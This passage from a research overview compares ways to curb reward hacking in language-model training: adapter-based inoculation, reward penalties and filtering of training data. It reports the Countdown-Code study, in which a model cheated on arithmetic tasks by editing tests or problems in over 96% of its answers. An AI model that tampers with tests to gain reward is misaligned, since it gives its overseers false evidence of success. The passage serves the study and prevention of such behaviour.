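Riché and colleagues replaced the inoculation prompt with a side model, a small set of additional weights called an adapter, which they trained to produce only the undesired trait. They froze this adapter, attached it while a second adapter learned from the mixed data, and then discarded it. BAdd does something similar for images. The method also works for behaviour that no prompt can produce. In one experiment, the model learned French from answers written in a cipher without reliably learning the cipher, whereas with inoculation prompting it still learned the cipher. The basic version created no new triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompting had created several. But it retained less of the desired trait than prompting did, so a method can weaken desired behaviour even without a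 penalty.

### A penalty and inoculation prompting compared

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward penalty and inoculation prompting on the same task. A language model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and it could cheat by editing the test or the problem. The model first learned from examples, 1.2% of which were cheating. After reinforcement learning without countermeasures, it cheated in over 96% of its answers. Under the penalty, an honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failure 0 and a detected cheat 1 − λ, where λ was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

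Both methods brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. The model learned the real task better with the penalty than with inoculation prompting. With the penalty, the share of problems it truly solved recovered and kept rising, but with inoculation that share dropped early in training and only partly recovered. While prompted to cheat, the model did so almost all the time, so it probably got little practice at solving problems.

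These penalties worked although a detected cheat still earned more reward than an honest failure. If the model solves a share s of the problems honestly, honesty earns more reward than cheating on average when s is greater than 1 − λ, which is 75% for the smallest penalty and 25% for the largest. The model could succeed honestly here, unlike on the problems with faulty tests in *hacktrace*. The detector was also unusually good, because any cheat had to change a file and a simple comparison of the files caught it. The penalty would lose much of its advantage if the detector missed a particular kind of cheating. Inoculation prompting needs no detector during training, so any existing detectors can be kept for later checks.

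Khalifa and colleagues got their best result by removing the cheating examples from the initial training data and then running the same reinforcement learning with no penalty. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model truly solved about 78% of the problems, more than under any other condition. This filtering requires a way to check every example for correctness, but only once, before training starts. They recommend filtering wherever such a check is feasible, and a penalty during training where it is not.
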